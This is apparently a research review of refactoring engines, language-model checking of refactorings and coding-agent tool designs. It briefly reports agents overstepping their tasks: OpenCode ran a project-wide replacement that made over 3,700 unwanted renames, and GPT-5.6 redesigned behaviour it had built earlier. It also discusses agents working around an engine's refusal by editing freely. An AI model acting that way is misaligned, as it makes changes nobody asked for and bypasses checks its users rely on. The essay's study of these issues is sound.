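Silent changes are harder to count. Eilertsen's thesis measured one type in Extract Local Variable, which stores the value of an expression in a new variable and uses the variable from then on. This goes wrong if the program changes the original value between two uses. To detect this, Eilertsen had the engine insert an assertion before each later use, which reports an error if the variable and the original expression no longer refer to the same object. The tool made 4,538 such refactorings in part of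 Eclipse's own source code, and two assertions failed when the project's tests ran. In both cases the expression seems to have been a call that created a new object every time, and Eilertsen did not consider the changes important. The tests can only reveal problems in code they run, so the true number may be higher.

Python engines do much worse in the available studies. *Bugs in the Shadows* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested Rope, a Python refactoring engine, on the language-processing library TextBlob, using a type checker to look for new errors. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi, 2026) then examined 217 apparently successful refactorings from the same experiment. A programmer with ten years of experience compared the code before and after each one and found that 64 had changed behaviour.

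| Study | Failures | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gligoric and colleagues, Eclipse for Java | 1.4% of refactorings | Failure in the engine or when compiling |
| Gligoric and colleagues, Eclipse for C | 7.5% of refactorings | Failure in the engine or when compiling |
| Eilertsen, Eclipse for Java | 2 of 7,665 assertions | A variable no longer matches the expression it replaced |
| Oliveira and colleagues, 2025, Rope for Python | 480 of 1,152 attempts | A new type error |
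| Oliveira and colleagues, 2026, Rope for Python | 64 of 217 apparent successes | One expert's judgement of the changed lines |

The Python figures don't measure how often refactorings fail in ordinary use. In the 2025 study, 316 of the 480 failures came from renaming a field or method to a Python keyword, which a programmer would hardly ever request. Those failures do show that Rope didn't check whether the new name was legal, the most basic precondition for a rename. In the 2026 study, 52 of the 64 changes came from Inline Method, which replaces calls to a method with the method's body and deletes the method. Thirteen distinct bugs caused the 64 changes, and Rope's developers accepted 12 of the bugs. None of the 13 appeared in tests of the same refactorings in PyCharm, PyDev and Visual Studio Code, where those tools supported them.

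Nobody seems to have measured how often mainstream refactoring engines silently change a program's behaviour when performing the refactorings that programmers or agents actually request. To evaluate the proposal, we would also need to compare that rate with the error rate of refactorings that models write themselves.

### Can a language model catch what the engine misses?

A language model could review each refactoring after the engine has made it. Gheyi and colleagues tested this in April 2026 on 226 known bugs from Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA and NetBeans. The original programs averaged about eleven lines. The researchers gave each model a program before and after the faulty refactoring and asked it to classify the change as correct, causing a compilation error or altering behaviour. For each change classified as altering behaviour, the model also had to write a test that gave different results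 on the two versions, and the researchers' software ran the test.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview classified 225 of the 226 correctly, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 214, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 212. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model small enough to run on a desktop computer, got 182.

Every refactoring in this set was faulty, so these scores measure how many bugs the models found but not how often they raise false alarms. Of the bugs, 185 cause compilation errors, which an ordinary compiler finds anyway. A program that always answered "compilation error" would score 82%, slightly more than GPT-OSS-20B.

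A second check would be useful for the other 41 bugs, which change behaviour silently. Gemini found 40 of them and the other three models found 38 each. But GPT-5.4 found only 24 when set to choose its most probable output at every step. The bug reports have also been public for years, some since 2005, so the models may have seen them in training.

Gheyi and colleagues measured false alarms separately, on 50 correct refactorings. GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected two (4%) and GPT-OSS-20B seven. Even a 4% false-alarm rate matters when real faults are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 refactorings silently change behaviour. A model that catches 93% of the bad refactorings and wrongly rejects 4% of the good ones would correctly reject about 9 and wrongly reject about 40. Fifty small examples are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and GPT-5.4 used more reasoning on them than on the main set.

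Large projects are also difficult because the model can't read all the code. Gheyi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the changed lines from 44 refactorings in real Java projects, and it answered "unknown" for 18. The lines didn't show whether other files still used the old names.

In both of GPT-5.4's false alarms, its test used reflection, a feature that lets a running program look up its own classes, methods and fields by name. The tests exposed a difference, but the researchers' definition of behaviour excluded it. That difference can matter for the many real programs that use reflection.

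### What the engine can't see

Suppose a programmer renames `record` to `logCharge`. No class in the billing program has a method with that name, so all of Opdyke's clauses hold. The engine updates every call, the program compiles and the tests pass. But the company also runs a nightly job that reads this configuration file:

```
audit.class  = TrialAccount
audit.method = record
```

The job uses reflection to find the method:

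```java
Class<?> type = Class.forName(config.getProperty("audit.class"));
Method audit  = type.getDeclaredMethod(
                    config.getProperty("audit.method"), int.class);
```

That night, Java looks for a method called `record` in `TrialAccount`, finds none, and the job stops. The engine had treated the word `record` in the file as plain text. Even an engine that analyses reflection would have trouble here. *Understanding and Analyzing Java Reflection* (2017) explains that when a program reads a name from an external file, static analysis may have to ignore the call, which makes the code it leads to invisible to the analysis. Other clues can narrow the possibilities. Here, the job looks up a method that takes one `int`, which rules out `renew`.

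Under Opdyke's definition of equivalence, the configuration file is part of the program's input, and for this input the two versions give different results. The rename therefore doesn't preserve behaviour, even though its preconditions hold. What the engine really establishes is a weaker claim:

```
pre(R, P)  and  closed(P)   ⇒   P ≡ P′
```

Here pre(R, P) means that the preconditions of refactoring R hold for program P, and closed(P) means that the engine analysed everything that depends on P's code. The engine checks pre(R, P) but assumes closed(P).

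Generated code can also violate the assumption. Many projects generate some of their source code from templates at every build. If a generated class calls `record`, the engine may correct the call in the generated file, but the next build will restore the old name. This usually causes a compilation error, so somebody notices.

A refactoring can pass its checks and still cause a failure much later, when the program loads data saved before the change. Java can write an object to a file and load it again, which programmers call serialisation. Unless a class declares its own version number, Java calculates one from details that include the names of its non-private methods. If the billing program saves trial accounts this way, renaming the method `record` changes the number, and Java can't load the old files. If the class declares a version number, the old files still load, but renaming a field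 can lose data, which is worse. For example, if a programmer renames the field `balance` to `credit`, the old files have no value for `credit`, so Java sets it to 0 and every restored account loses its balance.

Databases create similar links. Libraries that store Java objects in a database often use a field's name as the column name, so after the same rename they may look for a column that doesn't exist. Queries written as strings can also contain field names, as in `"SELECT a FROM Account a WHERE a.balance < 0"`. The compiler doesn't check the contents of strings, so the error appears only when the query runs.

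A library's developers may never see some of the code that uses it. If the billing code were a public library, renaming `record` would break every outside program that calls it. Subclasses are more dangerous. The safe sequence described earlier first renamed `Account.charge` to `debit`. Opdyke's clause 2 requires that no subclass already has a method called `debit`, but the engine can check only the subclasses in the code it has access to. A reseller might have written a subclass of `TrialAccount` with its own `debit(int)`, which prints a receipt. Once the reseller installs the new version, `renew` calls this method instead, and renewals print receipts without taking any money. This is the same mistake as in the original example, except that the clashing method is in another company's code.

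Opdyke's definition doesn't cover timing or memory layout, but other software may depend on them. Replacing a stored total with a method that recalculates it gives the same answers, but if the calculation is slow, a request may exceed its time limit. Some C programs save a data structure by copying its bytes to disk. If a refactoring moves a field within the structure, the new version misreads the old files.

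### Why Python is harder

In Python, even code that an engine has access to can be ambiguous. Python doesn't require programmers to declare variable types, so when an engine finds `a.record(5)`, it may not be able to determine whether `a` is a trial account or an audio recorder. It must either infer the likely type from the surrounding code or get it from the programmer. Programs can also add methods to a class while running, or use text to select a method.

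Python itself also calls certain methods by name. The 2025 study of Rope gives the example of a class with a method called `__lt__`, which Python runs when a program compares two objects with `<`. Rope renamed the method to `compare` and updated every visible reference. The expression `mark1 < mark2` doesn't contain the name `__lt__`, so Rope didn't change it, and the comparison failed when the program ran. This is a fault in Rope, because Python's manual lists these special names and a precondition could have checked for them. An engine has no such list for the names in a company's configuration files.

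Inheritance caused a less visible failure in the 2026 study. The `WordList` class had its own `extend` method, which converted each piece of text to a `Word` object before adding it to the list. Rope inlined the method and deleted it. However, `WordList` inherits from Python's built-in list type, which also has an `extend` method, so the remaining call used that one and added plain text without converting it. The program ran without an error but produced a list with items of the wrong type.

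In the same study, Oliveira and colleagues also gave the 217 refactorings to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which did not make the closed-world assumption and flagged 197 of them. These were the 64 that the expert had identified and 133 that the expert considered harmless. Its objections were typically that outside code might call a deleted method, that a subclass might override a new one, or that a program might list the names in a module. Such objections can be technically correct, but neither the model nor the expert had access to the rest of the project, so they couldn't check whether any such code existed. A tool that refused every refactoring that could conceivably break outside code would refuse nearly all of them.

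### Ways to reduce the risk

The simplest remedy is to search for the old name as text. IntelliJ IDEA can include comments, strings and non-code files in a rename, and lets the programmer review the matches. This would find `audit.method = record` if the file were in the same project. It would also find every other use of the word "record", and somebody would have to decide which ones refer to the method. The search would miss files outside the project and names that the program assembles from pieces.

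For code with unknown users, programmers can keep the old method as a wrapper that passes each call to the new one:

```java
@Deprecated
void record(int amount) {
    logCharge(amount);
}
```

The `@Deprecated` label warns programmers who still use the old name. The nightly job keeps working, and the company can delete the wrapper once nothing calls it. Kim and colleagues recommend the same technique for moving methods, because it leaves existing calls and the order of evaluation unchanged. Wrappers are less useful with subclasses. If an outside subclass has its own version of `record`, calls inside the billing program now go to `logCharge` and bypass that version. A wrapper method also doesn't help when a field in saved data is renamed.

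*It's Alive! What a Live Object Environment Changes in Software Engineering Practice* (2026) describes how a Pharo programmer can mark a method as deprecated and attach a rule for replacing calls to it. When the program reaches a call to the old method, Pharo rewrites that call in the source code. The programmer doesn't have to identify all the callers in advance, but calls that rarely run may keep the old name for a long time.

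Run-time checks can also cover facts that the engine couldn't establish beforehand. Eilertsen's assertions do this for values that may change between two uses. The nightly job could check at start-up that every method named in the configuration file exists, and report any that are missing. A coding agent could run this check right after a rename, provided it had access to the configuration the company actually uses.

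## How do coding agents use refactoring engines today?

Several products now offer coding agents a refactoring engine alongside other tools. In research systems, the engine filters a model's suggestions or carries out a series of renames the model has planned. One company has also used an engine to produce data for training its model in refactoring, and the trained model works without the engine.

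### Engines as tools for an agent

The simplest design is Strnisa's prototype in *AI-calls-Editor*. Claude Code sends a file path, a line and column number, and a new name to a Visual Studio Code extension, and the editor runs its own rename command. Strnisa built it mainly to save time and money. A good agent often gets a rename right by searching, editing, type-checking and running tests in a loop, but a single request is much cheaper.

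JetBrains builds a fuller version into IntelliJ IDEA and PyCharm, its environment for Python. According to JetBrains' *MCP Server*, both have included a server since version 2025.2 that offers their functions to outside agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way for an agent to find out which tools another program offers and to call them. Once the programmer has switched the server on and connected the agent, `rename_refactoring` appears among the agent's tools. For the billing program, a request would look like this:

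```json
{
  "tool": "rename_refactoring",
  "arguments": {
    "pathInProject": "src/TrialAccount.java",
    "symbolName": "record",
    "newName": "charge"
  }
}
```

The environment finds `record` in that file, updates all references to it and returns a success message. It returns an error message if it can't find the file or the name, or if the rename fails. This rename should fail, and a useful refusal would give the reason, for example (the wording is invented):

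```json
{
  "error": "Cannot rename TrialAccount.record to charge: it would override Account.charge(int), which renew() calls."
}
```

JetBrains doesn't document a reply of this kind. The tool's description doesn't mention the conflicts that a programmer would see, so it's unclear whether a conflict makes the rename fail or the tool proceeds as if someone had pressed "Refactor Anyway".

Kiro, a coding environment from Amazon Web Services, gives its agent two refactoring tools, which Kiro's *Refactoring made right* describes. One renames a symbol, meaning anything in the code that has a name, such as a function or a class. The other moves a file and corrects the import statements that refer to it. A rename takes two steps:

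1. Kiro asks the editor whether the selected item can have a new name at all. A keyword of the language, for instance, can't.
2. The language server works out every change the rename requires, and the editor applies them together. In Kiro's example, one request updates eight references and three imports across four files.

The first step resembles Eclipse's first round of checks. Kiro doesn't describe a check for clashes with the new name. For JavaScript and TypeScript, the editor's built-in language support performs the refactoring. For Java, Python and other languages, Kiro relies on whichever extension the user has installed, so two computers may apply different preconditions to the same request.

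Serena is an open-source set of tools that programmers can add to an existing agent. To rename a method, the agent identifies it by a path such as `TrialAccount/record`, which distinguishes it from a `record` method in another class. If a class has several methods with the same name, the path may also need the argument types. According to the tool directory Glama, the rename tool returns a summary indicating success or failure. Serena can use either language servers or a JetBrains plugin, and the project lists more refactorings for the plugin.

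| Tool set | Refactorings the agent can request | Does the documentation mention a conflict report? | Can the agent still edit freely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains' server | Rename | No | Yes, with patches, new files and shell commands |
| Kiro | Rename, move file | No | Yes |
| Serena with language servers | Rename, safe delete | No, only success or failure | Yes, with text replacement and shell commands |
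| Serena with the JetBrains plugin | Rename, move, inline, safe delete | Only for safe delete, which looks for remaining uses | Yes, with the same tools |

Serena's *Tools* lists the plugin's versions of move, inline and safe delete as still in beta and off by default. It also lists `replace_symbol_body`, which is not a checked operation, though it is easy to mistake for one. The language server finds where a method begins and ends, but the model writes the replacement and no precondition tests what the new code does. None of the four tool sets offers extract method, although Kiro names it as a candidate for a later version.

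By contrast, Explyt (2026) makes an agent for JetBrains environments that can rename, move and delete, and that receives the affected locations and any conflicts before the change goes ahead. The model therefore gets the conflict list that a programmer would otherwise read.

An agent doesn't have to use any of these tools. JetBrains writes in *Why IDE-Connected AI Agents Understand Your Code Better* that the agent decides when to query the environment. `rename_refactoring` is described to the model as always the preferred way to rename a symbol, but the model can still send a patch instead.

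### Engines that filter a model's suggestions

EM-Assist, a plugin for IntelliJ IDEA, uses a model to suggest extract method refactorings and IntelliJ's refactoring engine to discard the ones it can't perform. The developer selects a long method, and the plugin sends it to the model, which is OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by default. The model returns the first and last line of each passage it would extract and a name for the new method, but doesn't write any new code.

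The plugin repeats the request five to ten times to collect a range of suggestions, as Pomian, Bellur and colleagues (2024), in *EM-Assist*, explain. It then tests each one against IntelliJ IDEA's preconditions. Suppose a method contains these lines:

```java
int fee = amount / 10;
int total = amount + fee;
log("fee: " + fee + ", total: " + total);
```

If the model suggests extracting the first two lines, the plugin discards the suggestion because the third line needs both `fee` and `total`, and a Java method can return only one value. Other checks cover variables that the new method couldn't reach, and `return` or `break` statements that would work differently after the move.

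The plugin also drops suggestions that are legal but pointless, such as extracting a single line or nearly the whole method. It ranks the rest, partly by how often the model repeated them, and shows the developer the top three. IntelliJ IDEA then carries out the one the developer picks.

*Together We Go Further* (Pomian, Bellur and colleagues, 2024) tested the plugin on 1,752 extractions that developers had made in open-source projects. GPT-3.5 produced 22,741 suggestions, and the plugin discarded 17,356 of them (76.3%). The precondition checks removed 57.4% of all suggestions, and the usefulness rules removed another 18.9%. The plugin's top five suggestions included the developers' own extraction in 53.4% of cases, compared with 39.4% for the best earlier tool.

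These figures don't measure how often a model breaks a program when it refactors by itself. Many of the rejected suggestions wouldn't have compiled, so a compiler would have caught them too. The format may also have caused some of the errors. In one example, the model chose lines that began inside a loop and ended just after it, which would be an easy mistake to make when counting lines.

GPT-3.5 is also an old model, though GPT-4 wasn't clearly better in a smaller comparison on 122 methods. GPT-4 made about half as many suggestions per method (14 instead of 27), and roughly 43% of them were invalid, about the same as for GPT-3.5.

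MM-Assist, a later plugin from an overlapping team, applies some of the checks before the model chooses. In *Leveraging LLMs, IDEs, and Semantic Embeddings for Automated Move Method Refactoring*, Batole, Bellur and colleagues (2025) first asked GPT-4o directly which methods belonged in another class. Up to 80% of its suggestions were unusable, some because the model had invented the destination class. MM-Assist therefore removes methods that can't move, finds existing classes that could receive the others, and asks the model to pick from a shortlist.

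Both plugins drop any suggestion that fails a precondition without telling the developer. EM-Assist doesn't tell the model either, so the model can't try to work around the refusal.

### An agent that plans many renames

A refactoring engine renames one thing at a time, but a change of terminology usually affects several. For example, developers of the open-source project Apache Flink changed the term "join hint" to "query hint". They renamed 24 classes, methods, fields and variables, with changes in 39 files. They kept the old names of public methods such as `getAllJoinHints`, which other software might call.

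CoRenameAgent, which Bellur, Ullah and colleagues (2026) present in *Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring*, is an IntelliJ IDEA plugin for changes like this. It works as follows:

1. The developer makes the first rename, and a model infers a general rule from it, such as "change join to query".
2. The agent looks through the current file for other names that fit the rule and suggests new ones.
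3. The developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. After a rejection, the model adds an exception to the rule, such as "leave public methods alone".
4. IntelliJ IDEA carries out each accepted rename if its preconditions hold.
5. The agent searches for related files and repeats the process there.

The agent can't edit source code directly, but it can request renames and replace text in comments, which don't affect what the program does. IntelliJ IDEA checks, among other things, that a new name doesn't hide an existing variable or change which method a call reaches, so it should refuse to rename `record` to `charge`. When it refuses a rename, the agent receives an error message that describes the problem and can plan again. The agent gives up on a file after three failed tool calls in a row.

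Bellur and colleagues tested whether the agent finds the right names, using 1,573 renames that developers had made in seven open-source projects. In the table, precision is the share of a system's renames that the developers had also made, and recall is the share of the developers' renames that the system found.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CoRenameAgent with o4-mini | 45% | 53% |
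| o4-mini alone, without access to the whole project | 46% | 17% |
| OpenCode with o4-mini | 10% | 43% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 73% |

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent, and o4-mini is a small OpenAI model from 2025. CoRenameAgent had an advantage over the two general agents because it received feedback during the test from a program that stood in for the developer, accepting each suggestion that matched a real rename and rejecting the others. Codex found more of the renames without this feedback, but also made more unwanted ones. In one case, OpenCode ran a script that replaced `doc` with `document` throughout a project, causing more than 3,700 unnecessary renames.

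The feedback greatly improved precision. In a smaller test, the agent searched whole projects without it and reached a precision of only 11%. Letting the simulated developer reject suggestions raised this to 20%, and turning the rejections into exceptions raised it to 47%. Preconditions can't replace this feedback, because renaming something unrelated can leave the program's behaviour unchanged, in which case the preconditions don't block it.

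Access to a rename tool didn't solve the problem either. Bellur and colleagues gave Claude Code one for ten other changes in Flink, and the agent found 27% of the renames, with a precision of 21%.

Twenty graduate students then used CoRenameAgent on their own Java projects for a week. They spent about three and a half minutes per session reviewing its suggestions and accepted 91% of them, which led to 1,306 renames. That acceptance rate is far above the agent's precision in the benchmark. One reason may be that the benchmark counts a sensible rename as wrong if the original developers didn't make it. The students may also have approved some names without much thought.

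Neither test measures how often the renames changed a program's behaviour. Bellur and colleagues treat the engine as a guarantee of correctness, even though other researchers keep finding bugs in IntelliJ IDEA's refactorings.

### Preconditions as a source of training data

RefactorForge uses preconditions to choose what to train a model on. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026, *Software Engineering LLMs*) built it to improve a coding model used by more than 100,000 developers at a large technology company.

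RefactorForge first looks for code that meets the conditions for a particular refactoring. To remove an unused function, for example, it considers only private functions for which PyCharm finds no uses. For a rename, a language model proposes the new name, and ordinary software rejects Python keywords and other illegal names, a check that the Python engine Rope lacked. The change is then made by PyCharm or by Ruff, a tool that finds and fixes problems in Python code. RefactorForge keeps the change only if the project's tests still pass.

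Each successful change becomes an exercise for a model called GLM 5.3, which receives the original code and a short instruction but not the engine's solution. The model writes its own edits through OpenCode. If the result passes both the project's tests and a check that the requested change was made, RefactorForge can use the record of the attempt as training data.

This process produced 5,704 exercises from 306 Python repositories, and 4,572 records passed all the checks. Renames made up 96.4% of the exercises, because engines can perform them reliably and software can easily check the result. Only 134 exercises involved moving a function, and 71 involved removing unused code.

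After training on these records, the company's model solved 61% of the tasks in RefactorBench, a set of 100 Python refactoring tasks, up from 43%. Its score on a second benchmark, which covers seven programming languages, rose from 51% to 58%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the model only with its earlier version, so the gain may have come from extra practice on any well-checked tasks rather than from using preconditions to choose the tasks.

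The results also varied widely between operations. Before the training experiment, Ebrahimi and colleagues had tested two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM-5.1. GPT-5.2 solved 62% of RefactorBench and GLM-5.1 solved 51%, but both failed every Extract Class task. This refactoring moves some of a class's fields and methods into a new class. For example, a programmer might move the name, street and postcode from `Account` into a new class called `Customer`. GPT-5.2 also failed every task that involved moving a class or combining several arguments into one object. Newer models may do better.

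The company's model improved from 0% to 75% on tasks that involve combining arguments, although its training included no exercises of that kind. But RefactorBench has only about eight tasks per operation on average, so a few successes can produce a large jump. The model still failed every Extract Class task after training. RefactorForge had no exercises for this operation because software can check that a specified group of fields has moved but can't determine whether those fields belong together. Opdyke also left such decisions to the designer.

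### Who can get past a refusal?

The designs divide the work between model, engine and person in different ways:

| Design | Who picks the operation? | Who writes the changed code? | What happens after a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains' server, Kiro, Serena | The model | The engine for the listed refactorings, the model for everything else | The agent can make the change as a free-form edit |
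| EM-Assist | The model suggests, the developer chooses | The engine, using the model's name for the new method | The suggestion disappears |
| CoRenameAgent | The developer starts, the model suggests more, the developer approves | The engine, using the model's names | The agent can request another rename but can't edit code |
| RefactorForge, after training | The user or the model | The model | The engine no longer checks anything |

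CoRenameAgent is the only one of these agents that can't go ahead with a change after the refactoring engine rejects it. This restriction is workable because CoRenameAgent only does renaming.

A programmer could try to impose the same rule on a general agent. JetBrains lets users switch off individual tools on its server, including those for applying patches and creating files. By default, the server requires the user's approval before it runs a shell command. But Claude Code has its own Edit and Bash tools, so the programmer would have to disable those too. If `rename_refactoring` were the only tool left that could change code, the agent would be unable to get around a refusal or to fix a bug.

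## Is an agent safer when it acts through checked operations?

Confining an agent to checked operations prevents it from doing much of its usual work, so the restriction is worthwhile only if it prevents enough damage. Researchers have measured how often language models break programs when they refactor by rewriting the text, and others have compared the same agent's results with different tools. No published experiment appears to have confined an agent to operations with full preconditions and counted the damage it still does, so the evidence that this restriction makes agents safer is indirect.

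### How often do models break the code they refactor?

In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six language models to rewrite 364 short Python programs. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and five open models of modest size: CodeLlama, Codestral, StarChat2, Qwen-2.5 and Olmo-3. Each model rewrote every program twice, once to make it faster and once to make it simpler. The instructions were to return the program unchanged if the model couldn't improve it safely.

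Dristi and Dwyer compared the two versions of each program by differential fuzzing, which generates many inputs, runs both versions on each one and looks for a difference in the output. They used 2,000 inputs for a single function and 1,000 for a complete program, and counted a rewrite as a failure if even one output differed.

For example, suppose a model is asked to simplify this function:

```python
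def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The model replaces the body with `return max(numbers)`. Both versions return 8 for `[3, 8, 5]`, and a programmer who writes three or four tests may try only ordinary lists like this one. But the versions differ on inputs that a fuzzer would soon try. For an empty list, the original returns 0 and the new version stops with an error. For `[-4, -1]`, the original returns 0 and the new version returns −1.

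The models produced 4,368 rewrites, of which Dristi and Dwyer kept 3,538 after discarding those that timed out or didn't compile. GPT-4o changed the program's behaviour in 18.6% of its rewrites and Codestral in 35.1%, with the other models in between. Rewrites of complete programs changed behaviour more often (32.1%) than rewrites of single functions (22.1% and 25.3% in two collections). The models changed behaviour about as often when simplifying a program as when speeding it up.

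Of the 933 rewrites that changed behaviour, 202 (21.65%) passed every test that came with the programs. Having more tests didn't help much. The tests missed 22.4% of these rewrites in the collection with about 21 tests per program, and 21.6% in the one with three.

The true failure rate could be higher because, as *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out, finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one. But the models are old by now and had only one attempt, without being able to run anything, whereas a coding agent would run the tests and try again if one failed. Many of the rewrites, such as finding a faster algorithm, also have no counterpart in a refactoring engine. The study therefore shows that free rewriting is risky, but not how many of the failures an engine would have prevented.

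Error rates from other studies are hard to compare with these. Martinez, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models*, reviewed 50 studies and found that they used "accuracy" to mean very different things. For example, *Refactoring with LLMs* (2025) describes 76.3% of the suggestions in the EM-Assist study as incorrect, although some were legal changes that the plugin dropped as pointless.

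*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) looked in real projects for changes that could break other code. Agents made such changes less often than human developers overall (3.45% against 7.40%), but more often when refactoring (6.72% against 4.36%). The study did not assign both groups the same tasks, so agents may simply have received different refactoring work.

### How errors add up over many edits

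The table gives the chance of at least one failure in a series of changes, assuming, as before, that each fails independently. The failure rate per change is 18.6% for GPT-4o's rewrites.

That is too pessimistic for an agent that runs tests and discards every rewrite that fails one. In the fuzzing study, this would remove 731 of the 933 bad rewrites. If every equivalent rewrite passed, 202 of the remaining 2,807 rewrites would be bad, an error rate of 7.2% for the six models combined.

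| Error rate per change | 5 changes | 10 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.6% (GPT-4o, without tests) | 64% | 87% | 98% |
| 7.2% (all six models, after tests) | 31% | 53% | 78% |

So even with tests, ten changes would more likely than not include a silent failure. Real failures probably aren't independent, though. They may cluster in difficult code, and one misunderstanding can cause several bad edits. If the average error rate stays the same, clustering makes a sequence with no failures more likely than the table shows.

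Newer models still break things when they work on one project for a long time. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents long chains of requests and recorded where each chain first went wrong. For every model, the most common first failure was a regression, where the agent broke something that had worked before. Regressions made up 37% to 55% of first failures, depending on the model.

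Agents mostly broke their own earlier work. Of the 1,251 cases where a regression made an existing test fail, 1,111 involved a test from an earlier request in the same chain. The agents couldn't see those tests. In one chain, GPT-5.6 redesigned a feature it had added, after concluding that the feature was too new to have established behaviour to preserve. These requests generally asked for new behaviour, so a refactoring engine could have checked only part of the work.

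Errors wouldn't build up if every step preserved behaviour. Refactoring engines have bugs, but people can test a fixed transformation before an agent uses it. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) describes a test of 14 rule-based transformations, each applied at every possible place in three Python projects. The projects had between 10,060 and 19,917 tests each, and no test changed its result. The tests may have missed something, but this evidence supports every later use of the same transformations. A model writes each edit afresh, so a good record on earlier edits is weaker evidence about the next one.

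### Replaying a model's changes through an engine

A tool can also let the model rewrite the code freely and then keep only the changes that an engine can reproduce. *An Empirical Study on the Potential of LLMs in Automated Software Refactoring* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents one such tool, RefactoringMirror.

Researchers first tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, which newer models have long since replaced. They took 180 refactorings that developers had made in 20 Java projects, undid each one and asked the models to refactor the code. GPT-4 produced 176 solutions, 13 of them unsafe, and Gemini produced 137, 9 of them unsafe. Of the 22 unsafe solutions, 18 changed what the program did and 4 didn't compile.

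One of the failures was in JGit, a Java version of the Git version-control system. In simplified form, the original code was:

```java
String name = null;
if (start != null) {
    Ref ref = repo.findRef(start);
    if (ref != null) {
        name = ref.getName();
    }
}
```

GPT-4 had correctly carried out a refactoring a few lines earlier, but it also shortened this passage:

```java
String name = start != null ? repo.findRef(start).getName() : null;
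```

The new line still checks that `start` has a value, but no longer checks whether `findRef` found anything. If `findRef` finds nothing, the program now stops with an error.

RefactoringMirror deals with such cases in three steps:

1. It compares the original code with the model's version and lists the refactorings it recognises, such as "inline variable".
2. It works out the details that an engine needs, such as which variable to inline.
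3. It has IntelliJ IDEA carry out those refactorings on the original code, and discards everything else the model wrote.

Liu and colleagues ran RefactoringMirror on the 22 bad solutions, and three experts inspected the results. All the bugs were gone. The paper reports that the tool kept 33 of the 35 refactorings in those solutions, but its detailed account lists three losses. The detection software missed two refactorings, and IntelliJ IDEA did not support the third, which replaced an `if` statement with a one-line expression.

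GPT-4 made the same kind of replacement in JGit, leaving out a check. No precondition is needed to catch the omission, because unsupported changes never reach the final code. This policy would also discard a correct one-line version.

The test was small, with only 22 cases. Even if RefactoringMirror failed 13% of the time, it would have about a one in twenty chance of passing 22 independent cases. Liu and colleagues also didn't run it on the 291 safe solutions, so we don't know how many useful changes it would lose or how often the engine would introduce its own bugs.

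### What happens when agents get more structured tools?

Experiments with complete agents are closer to everyday use because the agent can explore a project and correct its own mistakes, but most of these experiments test tools that check far less than a refactoring engine does.

*CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeStruct, a tool developed at Amazon Web Services that lets an agent read and edit named parts of a program. The agent can ask to replace `TrialAccount.record`, for example, without quoting the old text. It still writes the new code itself, and CodeStruct rejects the edit only if it would leave the file with a syntax error. CodeStruct would therefore accept a replacement that renames `record` to `charge`.

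The team tested CodeStruct on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, each with tests that check whether the agent solved it. GPT-5 solved 67.2% with CodeStruct and 66.0% with ordinary text tools. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, gained the most, rising from 19.6% to 40.4%. With text tools it had often finished without changing anything, and CodeStruct reduced those empty results from 233 to 36.

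These gains came largely from reading code. When the team removed the reading tool, GPT-5-mini's score fell by 5.2 percentage points. Removing the editing tool, which contains the grammar check, lowered the score by only 1.4 points but raised the cost of running the model by 38.7%.

*Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026) tested coding agents with and without a language server. Claude Opus 4.8 had to rename six functions in the Python library Requests, and each function was used in two to six files. One version of the agent searched for the old name as text, while the others used the language server to find references. In every version, the agent wrote the edits itself, and the language server didn't check any preconditions.

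The agent completed every rename when it used text search. With the language server, it succeeded in 67% of attempts when the server returned only the locations of references, and in 83% when it also returned the surrounding lines. Both versions that used the language server failed on one function because a comment mentioned the old name, and a comment isn't a reference. The test counted any leftover use of the name as a failure, which makes sense for judging whether a rename is complete. But the comment doesn't affect what the program does, so this failure isn't evidence that the language server is unsafe.

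More seriously, Xu found that the language server reported only one of the 14 references to a function until the agent had opened the relevant files. A refactoring engine that relied on this incomplete index could approve a rename that breaks most of the callers. For a fair comparison, Xu had to make the server load all the files first.

The language server was much better than text search when many things shared a name. For a function called `parseAccept` in another project, only 7% of the call sites the agent found by text search were real. Across Xu's experiments on Requests, however, the language server reduced token use only for the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Model providers usually charge by the token, a unit of text.

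*RefactorPlatform* (Ben Amor, Mali and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent feedback from a language server after its edits. The agent was tested on RefactorBench, the 100 Python refactoring tasks also used to test RefactorForge. The feedback raised the success rate by only 3.7 percentage points on average. A search tool that returned complete functions and classes helped more. With this tool and detailed instructions, Qwen3.6-flash reached a success rate of 86%, compared with 73% for the agent that had only the feedback.

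Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance. The Python tests examine the structure of the finished code, so an agent could pass them with a rename that silently redirects a call, as long as the new names are in the right places.

Two further experiments changed the tools but added no checks on what the code means. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) compared six tool sets over 11,700 attempts at fixing issues. The sets ranged from shell commands alone to separate tools for searching, viewing and replacing text, but all gave the agent roughly the same abilities. Overall success rates were similar.

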